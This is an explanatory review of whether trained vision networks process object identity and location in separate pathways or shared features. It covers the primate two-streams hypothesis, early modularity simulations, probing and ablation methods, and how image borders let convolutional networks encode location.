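# Separate pathways or shared features for object identity and location in trained vision networks

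## What it means for identity and location to be processed separately

An artificial neural network for vision is a program that learns from example images to turn an image's pixels into a judgement about it, most often the name of the object it shows. To name the object, the network needs some internal record of its identity, meaning its category or which individual it is. Some networks also record the object's location in the image or scene, even when they weren't trained to report it. Neuroscientists call the two "what" and "where", and for more than forty years they have argued over whether the primate brain handles them in separate pathways. Researchers now ask the same question about trained networks. The answer depends on which of several meanings one gives to "where" and to "separate".

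### How networks turn an image into activations

A convolutional network processes an image in a stack of layers. Each layer applies a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights, at every position of its input. At each position, it computes a weighted sum of the values under the filter and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. One filter's outputs over all positions form a grid called a feature map, or channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of feature maps, so each of its outputs depends on a larger region of the original image. *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions* (Scholte, Losch and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known example, AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. The first convolutional layer detects edges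 and very simple shapes, and the last fully connected layer has 1,000 outputs. The numbers that a layer produces for a given image are its activations. A unit is one neuron or one channel.

Convolutional layers represent spatial layout explicitly, since the upper left cell of a feature map depends on the upper left of the image. A fully connected layer has no such grid. Each of its neurons receives input from every cell of every feature map, so any location information that remains is in the pattern of activations across neurons.

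Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer, which begins by cutting the image into square patches. An image of H × W pixels and patches of P × P pixels give N = HW/P² patches; at 224 × 224 pixels and P = 16 that makes 196, in a grid of 14 by 14. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, 768 numbers long in the "Base" version of the model. The network adds to it a second learned vector, the position embedding, which belongs to the patch's place on the grid. The input for patch *i* is then

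z_i = E x_i + p_i

where x_i holds the pixels of the patch, E is the linear map and p_i depends on *i* alone. Such a vector is a token. One further token, the class token, stands for no patch, and the final classifier takes its last state as input.

Two kinds of layer then alternate. An attention layer runs several attention heads in parallel (12 in the Base model). Each head computes a weight for every pair of tokens and uses the weights to pass information between patches. The other kind of layer transforms each token on its own. Apart from cutting the image into patches, the design builds in very little information about two-dimensional space. The position embeddings start out with none, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that in the lowest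 layers of vision transformers with large-scale training, some heads gather information from nearby and others from far away, whereas a convolutional network's early filters can only reach nearby pixels.

Patch tokens keep their order through the network, so they can be put back on their grid and analysed much like feature maps, as *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) explains. It is less clear how much of the layout lasts to the end. Raghu and colleagues found that tokens in the final block were most similar to the input patches at their own positions, and that this match was much looser in a ResNet, a common convolutional network. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that the last layer mixes the tokens until all hold roughly the same information. A classifier that received a single patch token still classified 75.75% of the validation images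 correctly, on average across patches. These findings are compatible, since a token may carry the class of the whole image and also keep a trace of its own patch. Neither measurement concerns the location of an object.

### The two-streams hypothesis and its revision

The terms "what" and "where" come from work on monkeys by Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin. In 1982 they proposed that two pathways leave the primary visual cortex, V1. A ventral stream runs to the temporal lobe and supports object recognition, while a dorsal stream runs to the parietal lobe and supports spatial vision. A pathway, or stream, in this sense is a series of processing stages that serves one function and is at least partly separate from the stages that serve another.

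Much of the evidence came from lesions. *Insights from the Evolving Model of Two Cortical Visual Pathways* (Baker and Kravitz, 2024) describes the critical comparison, in which monkeys either chose the covered food well closer to a landmark object or chose between two objects by appearance. Damage to parietal cortex selectively impaired the landmark task, and damage to temporal cortex selectively impaired the object task. To show that these areas depend on a route from V1, the experimenters damaged V1 in one hemisphere and the parietal or temporal area in the other, which left only a path crossing between the hemispheres. Performance suffered when they cut that path as well. *'What' and 'where' in the human brain* (Ungerleider and Haxby, 1994) describes brain scans of people who matched either faces or locations, in some conditions using the same pictures for both tasks. Matching faces activated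 occipitotemporal regions, while matching locations activated occipitoparietal regions.

In *Separate visual pathways for perception and action* (1992), Mel Goodale and David Milner revised the division, proposing that the ventral stream serves the perceptual identification of objects and the dorsal stream the visual control of actions directed at the same objects. In *One brain* (2006), they trace the idea partly to a patient, D.F., who could not recognise simple shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. She was very poor at describing the orientation of a slot, yet she could post a card into it without error. Patients with optic ataxia, which follows damage to the parietal lobes, show the reverse pattern. Many can report where an object is and what it looks like, but they reach inaccurately and fail to shape the hand to its size. A group led by Hideo Sakata had also found neurons in the monkey's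 dorsal stream that respond to the shape and size of an object the animal grasps. On this account, the dorsal stream processes shape as well as location, and the streams differ in whether they use vision for perception ("what") or action ("how").

Ungerleider and Haxby objected that D.F.'s brain damage was diffuse and most apparent in areas that feed both streams, so her spared skills might not depend on the dorsal stream. They also cited tests of 67 patients with parietal lesions, who judged distance and position poorly, which a purely motor defect would not explain. But Goodale and Milner report later scans that did show activity in D.F.'s dorsal stream when she grasped objects, and severe damage to the object area of her ventral stream. Baker and Kravitz now reject a simple split under either label. They describe two networks with extensive feedback and many links between them, but keep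 the word "pathway" because connections are denser within each network than between them. Scholte and colleagues add that neurons late in the ventral stream carry some positional information.

For an artificial network, the "what" versus "where" version predicts a split between kinds of information, while the later "what" versus "how" version predicts a split between uses. It therefore predicts no split in a network that outputs only the object's name, because everything the network computes serves that one use. Scholte and colleagues favour the later version, which fits their view that pathways form where one system must serve unrelated tasks.

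### Four senses of "where"

"Where" can mean different things. In the monkeys' landmark task, it meant how near one object was to another. For reaching, it means the target's direction and distance from the body. Studies of networks use the word just as loosely, for at least four different things.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog at the lower left, facing the camera, with a bicycle behind it and to the right. Token position is a patch's fixed place on a transformer's input grid. Patch 142, for example, is in row 11, column 2 in every image. Object location is where the dog is in the image, given for instance by the coordinates of its centre, and it varies from image to image. Pose and distance describe which way the dog faces and how far it is from the camera. Relations between objects include the dog being to the left of the bicycle.

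Shifting the whole scene 40 pixels to the right changes the dog's location but not its pose or its relation to the bicycle. Token positions don't change either, because the grid is fixed. Moving only the bicycle to the dog's other side reverses the relation but leaves the dog's location the same, and turning the dog around on the spot changes only its pose. Decoding the patch number from every token, even with perfect accuracy, therefore reveals nothing about the dog. The position embeddings are part of the input, so the same decoding would work on a blank image.

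Experiments on trained networks give reason to keep these senses distinct. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) examined, layer by layer, a vision transformer trained only to classify images. Boundaries were easiest to read at layers 5 and 6, and depth, the distance of surfaces from the camera, at layer 8. The evidence on relations comes from models that join an image encoder to a language model. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested such models on images of coloured squares, swapping token activations to alter the encoded left-to-right order. The swaps changed the models' answers, and the paper traced the order to strips of tokens that included the background. A search confined to the tokens that cover an object might therefore find its identity but miss much of the information about its neighbours.

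### Four levels of separation

Some architectures split a layer into branches, which *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) defines as parts that process information independently before the network combines their results. Identity and location are separate at this level if different branches process them. Branches can specialise without anyone assigning them a task. *Branch Specialization* describes how neurons and circuits with related functions tend to group in the same branch. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports that in InceptionV1, a branched convolutional network, similar features appear in branches of the same filter size across layers. This grouping does not by itself show that identity and location are processed in different branches.

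At the level of units, separation means that some neurons or channels encode identity and others encode location, with little overlap. Many units instead have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to several variables at once. For example, a unit might respond strongly to a dog on the left but weakly to a dog on the right or a cat on the left.

Mixed units do not settle the matter, however. Suppose two units have the activations

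a = i + l and b = i − l

where i stands for identity and l for location, each simplified to a single number. Both units respond to both variables, and silencing either one leaves a number from which nobody can recover identity or location. Yet a + b = 2i contains no trace of location, and a − b = 2l contains no trace of identity. Removing the direction of the sum from the pair of activations erases identity and leaves location whole. A set of directions like this is a subspace of the layer's activation space, and it need not line up with individual units.

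In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found separate subspaces for functions that share units in trained vision models, language models and recurrent networks. They used 11 cognitive tasks for the recurrent networks and tried to disrupt two of them separately: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In one type of network, silencing units scored 0.00 on their index of selective damage. Removing subspaces scored 0.37 when the axes defining them had to be at right angles, and 0.47 without that restriction. In the vision models, they found separate subspaces for "content" and "style", although overlapping populations of units encode the two. But their "content" includes both object identity and spatial layout, so this result doesn't show whether identity and location are processed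 separately.

Vision transformers add operations in attention. A head sets its weight for a pair of tokens by comparing a vector computed from one with a vector computed from the other. At the input each token is the sum of a content part c and a position embedding p, so the comparison of tokens *i* and *j* (leaving normalisation aside) breaks into four terms:

(c_i + p_i)ᵀ M (c_j + p_j) = c_iᵀMc_j + c_iᵀMp_j + p_iᵀMc_j + p_iᵀMp_j

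Here M stands for the head's learned weights. The head connects patches mainly by their content if the first term dominates, and mainly by their position on the grid if the last term does. The operations on content and position can therefore be separate even though every token carries both kinds of information, mixed in the same units. Position in this formula means token position, and linking it to an object's location requires further evidence.

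A network can process identity and location separately at one of these levels and together at another. For example, two branches may each carry both variables, and a network without branches may still have specialised units. If different units carry the two variables, then different subspaces do too, because each set of units spans a subspace. The two-unit example shows that the reverse is not always true.

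### Reading out, using, disrupting alone

The weakest claim about a variable is that one can read it out of a network's activations. Researchers test this by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression, on the frozen activations. A linear probe for an object's coordinates has the form ŷ = Wh + b, where h is the vector of activations at one layer. Researchers fit W and b on some images and test the probe on others. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that anything depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later computation accesses. Low accuracy is even less informative, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that it is poor evidence of absence because something else may be able to extract what the probe could not. A more powerful probe does not simply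 fix this, since *Probing Classifiers* (2021) relays the worry that a complex probe may infer features the network does not use.

Feature maps and patch tokens preserve part of an image's layout before any training, so a probe for location may succeed because of the architecture alone. *From Edges to Depth* therefore includes matched controls with random weights.

The claim that a network uses a variable is stronger than the claim that the variable can be decoded, and supporting it requires intervening on the network. Ablation means removing or silencing part of a network, such as a branch, unit, attention head or direction in activation space, and measuring which abilities suffer. Patching, a related method, replaces activations with those from another image. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that decoding and patching can give different results in vision transformers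 that count objects. In the final layer, probes decoded the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. Patching the object tokens in the middle layers flipped the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

A still stronger claim is that one can disrupt a network's use of identity or location alone. If an ablation lowers a network's accuracy at naming objects from 80% to 50% but leaves its accuracy at telling left from right at 95%, the damaged part could be an identity module, meaning a part whose damage impairs one function and spares another. But choosing among 1,000 names is harder than choosing between two sides, and perhaps any damage impairs the harder task first. A second ablation that impairs left–right judgements and spares naming would be strong evidence against that explanation.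 Together, the two results form a double dissociation, which Saha and colleagues call the gold standard for modularity in neuroscience. Ungerleider and Haxby cite a human example involving two men with brain lesions. One had trouble recognising faces camouflaged by shadows, and the other had trouble learning a maze.

Even a double dissociation shows only that each of two functions depends on something the other can do without, so it leaves open how much they share. The brain's two visual streams, for example, both start from V1. To find what two functions share, researchers need the circuit for each, meaning the subset of components and connections they have shown to carry out the behaviour. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe the study of such circuits as the focus of mechanistic interpretability and suggest that each study state whether its claim concerns what a system computes,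 by which steps, or in which components. If researchers had one circuit for naming an object and another for locating it, they could list the components that occur in both.

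## Whether learning both tasks splits a network into branches

A network could most simply keep identity and location apart by handling them in separate branches. In the late 1980s, researchers began using small artificial networks to study why the brain has two visual streams and whether such a division makes learning easier. Their experiments bear on two claims. The first is that a network built with separate parts for the two tasks learns them faster or more accurately than a network without them. The second is that training on both tasks is enough to produce separate parts. The first claim could be true and the second false, because training adjusts the weights of one network without comparing it to a network wired differently.

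### The efficiency argument

The case for a split has four steps:

1. Identifying an object requires responses that ignore its location.
2. Locating an object requires responses that ignore its identity.
3. Units that serve both tasks therefore receive conflicting corrections during training.
4. A network that gives each task its own units therefore learns better.

If evolution or learning favours whatever works better, one might add that brains and networks should end up split.

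*Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties* (O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues, 1990) describes a visual system that "divides and conquers". The temporal lobe ignores location over a wide range, which helps with recognition, while the parietal lobe encodes specific locations, which helps with reaching and with tracking a moving object.

The third step concerns how networks learn. The early models had a layer of input units, one layer of hidden units and a layer of output units, and learned by backpropagation. This procedure works out how the error would change with each weight and then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a hidden unit with activation h feeds both the identity outputs and the location outputs. The change to a weight w leading into that unit is

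Δw = −η (∂E_what/∂h + ∂E_where/∂h) ∂h/∂w

where η is the learning rate and E_what and E_where are the errors on the two tasks. If the identity error calls for a higher h and the location error for an equally lower one, the terms in the bracket cancel. The weight then stays where it is, although both outputs are wrong. Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000), in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, call this neural interference. When a hidden unit feeds only one set of outputs, one of the two terms is always zero and there is nothing to cancel.

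The third step doesn't follow from the second, because the hidden units behind an identity output may carry location even though the output itself must ignore it. As with the two mixed units described earlier, a later layer may be able to separate the variables. An experiment by O'Reilly and colleagues suggests the same. Neurons in the relevant temporal and parietal areas all respond to stimuli over large parts of the visual field, yet only the parietal ones seem to encode location. The researchers trained networks to report where a single point lay on a 7 × 7 grid, using 24 input units with fixed response profiles. The error fell as more of these units had their strongest response away from the centre of the grid. The networks could thus recover location from the pattern across many broadly responding units, even though no single unit specified it. Whether sharing units causes interference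 therefore depends on how easily training finds a workable mixture, which only experiments can settle.

### Nine shapes in nine places

Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, trained small networks to classify and locate a shape at the same time. Bullinaria (2001) rebuilt the task and describes it in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*. The input was a 5 × 5 grid of cells, each on or off. Each of nine shapes filled five cells of a 3 × 3 block, and the block could sit in nine places on the grid, which made 81 images. The network had 25 input units, 18 hidden units and 18 output units, of which nine were for the shape and nine for its location.

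In the unsplit version, every hidden unit fed all 18 outputs. In the split versions, some hidden units fed only the shape outputs and the rest fed only the location outputs. Di Ferdinando and colleagues report that the best division gave 14 hidden units to shape and 4 to location, and that its final error was practically zero. They attribute its success to shape being the harder task. With these images, a network can find the location without hidden units, by taking weighted sums of the input cells.

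The split network had the advantage even though it had fewer weights. The unsplit network had 774 weights, 450 into the hidden layer and 324 out of it. Splitting the hidden units halved the weights out of that layer to 162, for a total of 612.

Later papers often state the result more strongly than the original study did. Di Ferdinando and colleagues write that modular networks learned the task much better than non-modular ones. But Rueckl and colleagues, who ran the original study, reported that splitting led to better performance "only under some circumstances", and that split networks formed more efficient internal representations provided that both streams had enough resources. O'Reilly and colleagues, including Kosslyn, who had also worked on the original study, add that the hidden units had to be split in the right proportion. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a split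 helps if a good division has already been found. It doesn't test whether a network would split itself, since the researchers fixed the connections before training.

Di Ferdinando and colleagues tested whether simulated evolution would produce the division. Each network inherited 18 genes, one per hidden unit, that determined whether the unit connected to the shape outputs, the location outputs or both. In each generation, the 20 best of 100 networks had five offspring each, with random mutations. When the networks learned their weights by backpropagation within each generation, the average network in the last generation had 12.2 hidden units for shape, 4.7 for location and 1.1 for both. Its error was 1.6 on shape and 0.0 on location.

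A second version of the simulation, in which evolution set the weights as well as the connections, failed. After 10,000 generations the total error was still about 40, and most of it came from the shape task. In seven of the ten runs, evolution gave more hidden units to location than to shape. Di Ferdinando and colleagues attribute this to the early generations, when networks reproduced if they were good at location, the easier task. Hidden units went to location, and mutation could not reassign them afterward. In the other three runs shape did get more units, but the error stayed high. Giving shape more units was therefore of little use without a way to learn good weights. Even in the successful version, selection among many networks produced the split. Backpropagation within each network could not change which outputs a hidden unit fed.

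### Experts that compete for the tasks

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto tried in 1991 to let learning itself assign the tasks. Their design contains several complete networks, called experts, and a gating network that decides how much each expert contributes. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, describe a later version and its results on the nine shapes and nine places. Its output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs,

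y = Σᵢ gᵢ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the output of expert i, and the gating network sets the weights gᵢ, which are positive and add up to one. During training, the correction to each expert is proportional to

gᵢ exp(−‖y* − yᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

divided by the sum of the same expression over all experts. Here y* is the correct output and σᵢ sets how quickly the value drops as the expert's error grows. The expert that already comes closest to the right answer gets most of the correction, so it becomes still better at that kind of example, while the others hardly change. The gating network meanwhile shifts its weights towards the expert that did best.

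Jacobs and Jordan used three expert networks, one with 36 hidden units, one with 18, and one with none. The design performed one task at a time, and an extra input specified whether to name the shape or give its location. In every simulation, the expert without hidden units learned the location task and one of the larger experts learned the shape task. The design thus matched each task to a network with a suitable structure, which the researchers had done themselves in Rueckl and colleagues' experiment.

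This comes closer to a network that splits itself, but much of the split was built in. The researchers supplied separate experts and a learning rule that makes experts specialise. The gating network's only input was the signal naming the task, so it could divide the work by task or not at all, but not by shape or by region of the grid. Bullinaria later makes a similar objection in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, arguing that it is difficult to set up such a system without a bias towards modularity. Once he removed the bias and let the learning settings and the architecture evolve, whether modules appeared depended on the error function, as it did in ordinary networks.

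### The role of the error function

Bullinaria first confirmed the original result in his 2001 simulations. He evolved the learning rates and hidden-unit connections of a population of 200 networks, each with 18 hidden units. He trained each network as Rueckl and colleagues had, by reducing the squared difference between the actual and correct outputs. The population soon became modular. Almost no hidden units served both tasks, and the division of units between the tasks was close to the one that had worked best in 1989.

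He then replaced squared error with cross-entropy, which penalises an output according to the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The population evolved to be completely non-modular, with every hidden unit serving both tasks, and it learned better than the modular population had. Changing the rule for selecting which networks reproduced made little difference.

The explanation lies in how large a correction each measure produces. The output units in these networks pass their input through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps the output o between 0 and 1. For a weight from a hidden unit with activation h to an output with target t, the two corrections are

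squared error: Δw = η h (t − o) · o(1 − o)

cross-entropy: Δw = η h (t − o)

The extra factor o(1 − o) is the slope of the sigmoid, and it is close to zero whenever the output is near 0 or 1, even if the output is badly wrong. For an output of 0.02 and a target of 1, ignoring the factors η and h, the correction is 0.98 under cross-entropy but only about 0.019 under squared error, roughly fifty times smaller. Squared error gives a larger correction (0.125) to an output of 0.5, even though that output is much closer to the target.

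Learning one task can interfere with the other by pushing the network's outputs for it towards the wrong extreme. A network trained with squared error recovers slowly from this, so keeping the tasks apart helps. A network trained with cross-entropy recovers quickly and can benefit from having all its hidden units available for both tasks.

Bullinaria's later study tested this account by altering the squared-error rule. With targets of exactly 0 and 1, learning was much worse than with the targets of 0.1 and 0.9 used in 1989, and modular networks evolved again. When he added a constant of 0.1 to the slope to keep it above zero, non-modular networks evolved and learned almost as fast as those trained with cross-entropy. Every learning rule did significantly worse when he paired it with the opposite architecture from the one that had evolved for it. But cross-entropy with a modular network still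 beat the other rules, so the error function mattered more than the architecture.

When the measure of error could also evolve, as a mixture of squared error and cross-entropy, it moved almost entirely to cross-entropy, and the networks became non-modular. They learned all 81 images in about 18 passes through the set. Non-modular networks evolved at sizes from 9 hidden units, about the minimum for the task, to 1,000. The squared-error result was less consistent. In the 2001 simulations with 36 hidden units, modules evolved only some of the time, and changing just the random numbers could reverse the outcome.

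These findings weaken the argument that interference makes a split network better. Interference occurs, but a good learning rule can cope with enough of it that sharing becomes the better option. This matters for modern networks because they usually avoid the 1989 problem. Image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. Networks that report coordinates often use squared error, but usually with linear outputs, whose slope is constant.

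Bullinaria found one condition that brought modules back even with cross-entropy. He limited the proportion of possible connections a network could have between its hidden and output layers, as the volume of nerve fibres limits connections in a brain. As he lowered the proportion from one towards a half, the number of hidden units serving both tasks fell almost linearly, and below a half it stayed close to zero. A complete split also leaves half the connections in place, since each hidden unit then feeds nine outputs instead of 18, so a network that must lose half its connections does best to lose the ones that mix the tasks.

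Other work suggests that physical limits also affect whether modules form. Bullinaria reports simulations with Bowers in which connections grew along simulated chemical gradients. Modules appeared only when the researchers limited the length of connections and placed the outputs for the two tasks far enough apart. Jacobs and Jordan had earlier obtained modules by favoring short connections, but Di Ferdinando and colleagues object that the pair had placed the units so that modules would tend to form. Tosh, in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, cites evidence that large modular networks are slightly more efficient than non-modular ones, but finds that this advantage doesn't drive modularity to evolve.

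All of these simulations used evolution or a growth rule to decide how the network was wired. By contrast, according to Bullinaria, it is well known that ordinary training by gradient descent tends to spread processing over all the hidden units of a fully connected network, and that modules do not emerge.

### Sharing in deep networks

A deep network can share early processing between tasks and separate them in later layers. In 2017, Scholte and colleagues tested whether training produces this pattern. They predicted that two related tasks would share units throughout the network, while two unrelated tasks would share units in early layers but progressively fewer in later ones.

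Two versions of AlexNet were trained on the same half a million or so photographs, each overlaid with a three-letter label of random position, size and colour. Both versions learned to sort the objects into 234 specific categories. The first also learned to sort them into 15 broader categories, which depends on much the same features. The second also learned to identify which of 15 text labels was overlaid. Only the output layer was divided between the two tasks, so nothing in the earlier layers required units to specialise.

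Scholte and colleagues measured how much each unit contributed to each task by averaging out its effect and recording how the network's classifications changed. In layers 2 to 5, units contributed much more evenly to both tasks in the network with related tasks than in the one with unrelated tasks, though the latter still had some shared units in every layer. The first layer showed less sharing than predicted. As a possible explanation, they suggest that reading text depends mainly on horizontal and vertical lines. The last, fully connected layers are hard to interpret because training randomly silences units, which spreads processing so widely that removing one unit changes little.

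This is some evidence that training can produce partly specialised units where no one has built branches. The researchers displayed the sharing as coloured maps of the units, which show a visible contrast between the two networks but give no estimate of how much sharing each contains. Neither network had to report where anything was. Recognising objects and recognising text both count as identity tasks here, and because the labels appeared at random places, both tasks rewarded responses that ignore location. Applying the result to identity and location also requires assuming that these two tasks are unrelated. Scholte and colleagues regard vision for recognition and vision for action as mostly unrelated, but their experiment did not test this.

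*Branch Specialization* and Bozoukov's study of InceptionV1 both report that branches built into a network can learn different features during training. *A Dual-Stream Neural Network Explains the Functional Segregation*, by Choi, Han and colleagues, cites a study by Bakhtiari and colleagues in which two parallel pathways, trained by prediction, came to resemble the ventral and dorsal streams. But in all these cases, the designers divided the network before training, and training determined only which features each branch learned.

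Built-in branches don't guarantee specialisation either. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* found that structurally separate modules in small networks generally did not specialise unless the separation was extreme and the features of the environment could be meaningfully separated. *Modeling the Cortical Visual Pathways Using Artificial Neural Networks* describes simulations by Han and Sereno which suggest that even when each pathway has its own task, identity or space, both pathways actively retain both kinds of information.

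Many object detectors have separate branches for identity and location because engineers build them that way. A detector outputs a category and a bounding box (the coordinates of a rectangle around the object) for each object in an image. In these designs, a shared stack of layers, called the backbone, computes features for both outputs, and separate groups of layers, called heads, then compute the category and the box. The backbone must therefore carry the information both tasks need. Since engineers choose where the heads divide, the design is not evidence that a network splits itself.

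### One pathway or two at equal capacity

A fair test of whether a split helps must give the split and unsplit networks the same capacity, because adding a pathway usually adds weights. Mirebrahimi, Plaut and Behrmann (2026) made this comparison with convolutional networks in *Computational Advantages of Pathway Specialization for Object Recognition and Visually-guided Grasping*. They rendered about 450 three-dimensional objects from 250 viewpoints, varying position, scale and rotation, which gave about 150,000 images. The objects fell into 15 specific categories within three broader ones. Each image had a category label and the endpoints of a suitable grasp.

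One network used a single pathway to both categorise and grasp objects. Another, of matched capacity, had shared early layers and then a separate pathway for each task. A third network learned only to categorise, and a fourth only to grasp. The researchers tested them on new viewpoints, on new objects from familiar categories, and on objects from new categories. In all three tests, the two-pathway network needed significantly less training than the single-pathway network to reach a set level of grasping performance. The two-pathway network also categorised as well as the network trained only on categorisation, and improved as quickly.

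The researchers also compared the two tasks' corrections to the weights and found that separate pathways reduced interference in the late layers. This supports the third step of the efficiency argument in networks far larger than those of 1989. But sharing also has benefits. With new viewpoints and new objects from familiar categories, both networks that learned the two tasks together improved more at grasping than the network that learned grasping alone. With new categories, only the network with two pathways kept this advantage. Learning to categorise evidently helped grasping, which is hard to explain if the two tasks need entirely different features.

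These results appeared as a conference poster, and its abstract gives no error rates, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Grasping also differs from locating, because the right place to put the fingers depends on an object's shape as well as its position. The task therefore doesn't reward responses that ignore what the object is, and it fits Goodale and Milner's "how" better than "where". A network that only had to report coordinates might gain either more or less from separate late layers. The comparison does show that a split can help when a designer puts it after a shared early stage, but not whether the single pathway had developed specialised units of its own.

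### Networks designed with two streams

Other researchers build two streams into a network because the brain has them, and then study what the network can do. Choi and colleagues gave their WhereCNN and WhatCNN similar convolutional backbones but different inputs and goals. WhereCNN takes a wide, coarse view and predicts which parts of a scene attract people's gaze, while WhatCNN takes a narrow view around each chosen point and recognises objects. The designers chose this division, and it doesn't quite separate identity from location, because WhereCNN learns where people look rather than where a given object is. The researchers also trained WhereCNN on object recognition before retraining it to predict gaze, so the spatial task started from features learned for identity.

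Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, tested whether separate inputs for content and location help a network to count. Their network looks at an image of letters through a series of glimpses. One stream processes what each glimpse contains, the other receives its x and y coordinates, and a later module combines the two. They trained the network to count letters, then tested it on letters and brightness levels it had never seen. It counted correctly in 97.1% of these images, compared with 63.0% for an ordinary convolutional network. When the images also contained distracting letters to ignore, the dual-stream network was correct in 95.5% and the convolutional network in 25.5%, close to the reported chance level of 25%.

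Removing the coordinates, in both training and testing, reduced accuracy on the simpler version of this test to 48.0%. Removing the contents of the glimpses reduced it to 80.4%. With distractors, accuracy fell sharply in both cases, to 52.7% without coordinates and 42.1% without contents. The task evidently needs both kinds of information. However, the researchers supplied location as a pair of numbers, so the network never had to extract it from an image. The result shows that a network can make good use of location when it receives it separately from content, but not that learning would separate the two.

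Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ReGraph*, built a model with two streams that recognises actions in short videos, such as pushing something from left to right. The "where" stream receives many frames in greyscale at low resolution, together with features from networks already trained on depth, motion and salience. The "what" stream receives a few detailed colour frames and features from a network trained on objects. A one-way link lets higher layers of the "where" stream influence lower layers of the "what" stream. Kang and colleagues compared several versions, and counted how many tokens each one received:

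| Version | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "What" stream only | 2,352 | 60.38% |
| "Where" stream only | 2,352 | 71.69% |
| Two streams, equal frame rate and resolution, no link | 4,840 | 69.78% |
| Two streams, different frame rate and resolution, no link | 4,704 | 72.25% |
| Two streams, different frame rate and resolution, with link | 4,704 | 74.57% |

The full model, which has two streams, scored highest in the table, but the single-stream versions received only half as many tokens, and the table includes no single stream with the full number. Even with this disadvantage, the "where" stream alone did better than two streams with equal frame rate and resolution. Giving the streams different inputs raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, and linking them added another 2.3. Having two streams was therefore not enough to improve this model, and the benefit came from their different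 inputs and the link between them.

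## Reading identity and location from the same layers of convolutional networks

Most convolutional networks have a single pathway, so any information they hold about identity and location passes through the same layers. Researchers have probed those layers for both variables, often in networks trained on only one of the two tasks, and have usually found both. But a probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned, and one layer can hold two variables without mixing them, so finding both in the same layer is not enough to establish that they share features.

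### Linear probes and their controls

To fit the linear probe for location described earlier, ŷ = Wh + b, researchers often choose W and b to minimise

Σₙ ‖yₙ − Whₙ − b‖² + λ‖W‖²

where yₙ is the object's location in training image n and hₙ holds one layer's activations for that image. The second term, called a ridge penalty, discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength. A linear probe for identity computes a score for each category c,

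s_c = w_c · h + b_c

and picks the category with the highest score. Both kinds of probe can only multiply activations by fixed weights and add up the results. If one succeeds, the network's next layer could recover the variable just as simply.

Probes often have many weights. The last feature maps of ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, contain 512 × 7 × 7 = 25,088 activations for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. A probe with one weight per activation for each output can fit almost any labels on a few thousand images, even meaningless ones, so only its accuracy on new images counts. Even that accuracy can be misleading, because if two thirds of the objects are in the middle of the picture, a probe that always answers "middle" will be right two thirds of the time. Researchers can measure this effect by shuffling the labels, so that each training image gets the location from some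 other image, and fitting the probe again. Any accuracy that remains doesn't come from the activations.

Another control is to test the location probe on objects that were absent from its training. If most dogs in the training images are on the left and most bicycles are on the right, the probe may do well by detecting dogs, which this test would expose. An identity probe needs the opposite test, with familiar objects in new places. If the location probe works for new objects, this also shows that the same weighted sum tracks location whatever the object is.

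Finally, as noted earlier, a comparison with an untrained network separates what training adds from what the architecture provides.

Passing all these tests doesn't show whether a network represents identity and location separately. Both probes work equally well whether one unit carries identity and another carries location, or both units mix the two, as in the pair described earlier.

### How borders reveal location

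A convolutional filter has the same weights everywhere, so moving an object moves the pattern in the feature map by the same amount and changes nothing else. Many networks then apply global pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average or maximum. Neither depends on where in the map the values occur, so pooling should remove the object's location.

This argument assumes an image without borders. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, worked out what the borders change. In one dimension, a filter f with 2k + 1 weights turns an image x of n pixels into

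y[t] = Σⱼ f[j] x[t − j], with j running from −k to k

Near the ends of the image the filter needs pixels that don't exist, and the usual remedy, zero padding, fills in zeros. The network computes outputs only for t from 1 to n. Pixel a contributes to output a + j through the weight f[j], so it meets that weight only if a + j lies within this range. The number of weights that pixel a meets is therefore

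- a + k near the left end (a ≤ k)
- n − a + k + 1 near the right end (a > n − k)
- 2k + 1 everywhere else.

A filter with five weights (k = 2) applies three of them to the first pixel, four to the second, and all five to pixels farther from the ends. In two dimensions, a 5 × 5 filter applies only 9 of its 25 weights to a corner pixel.

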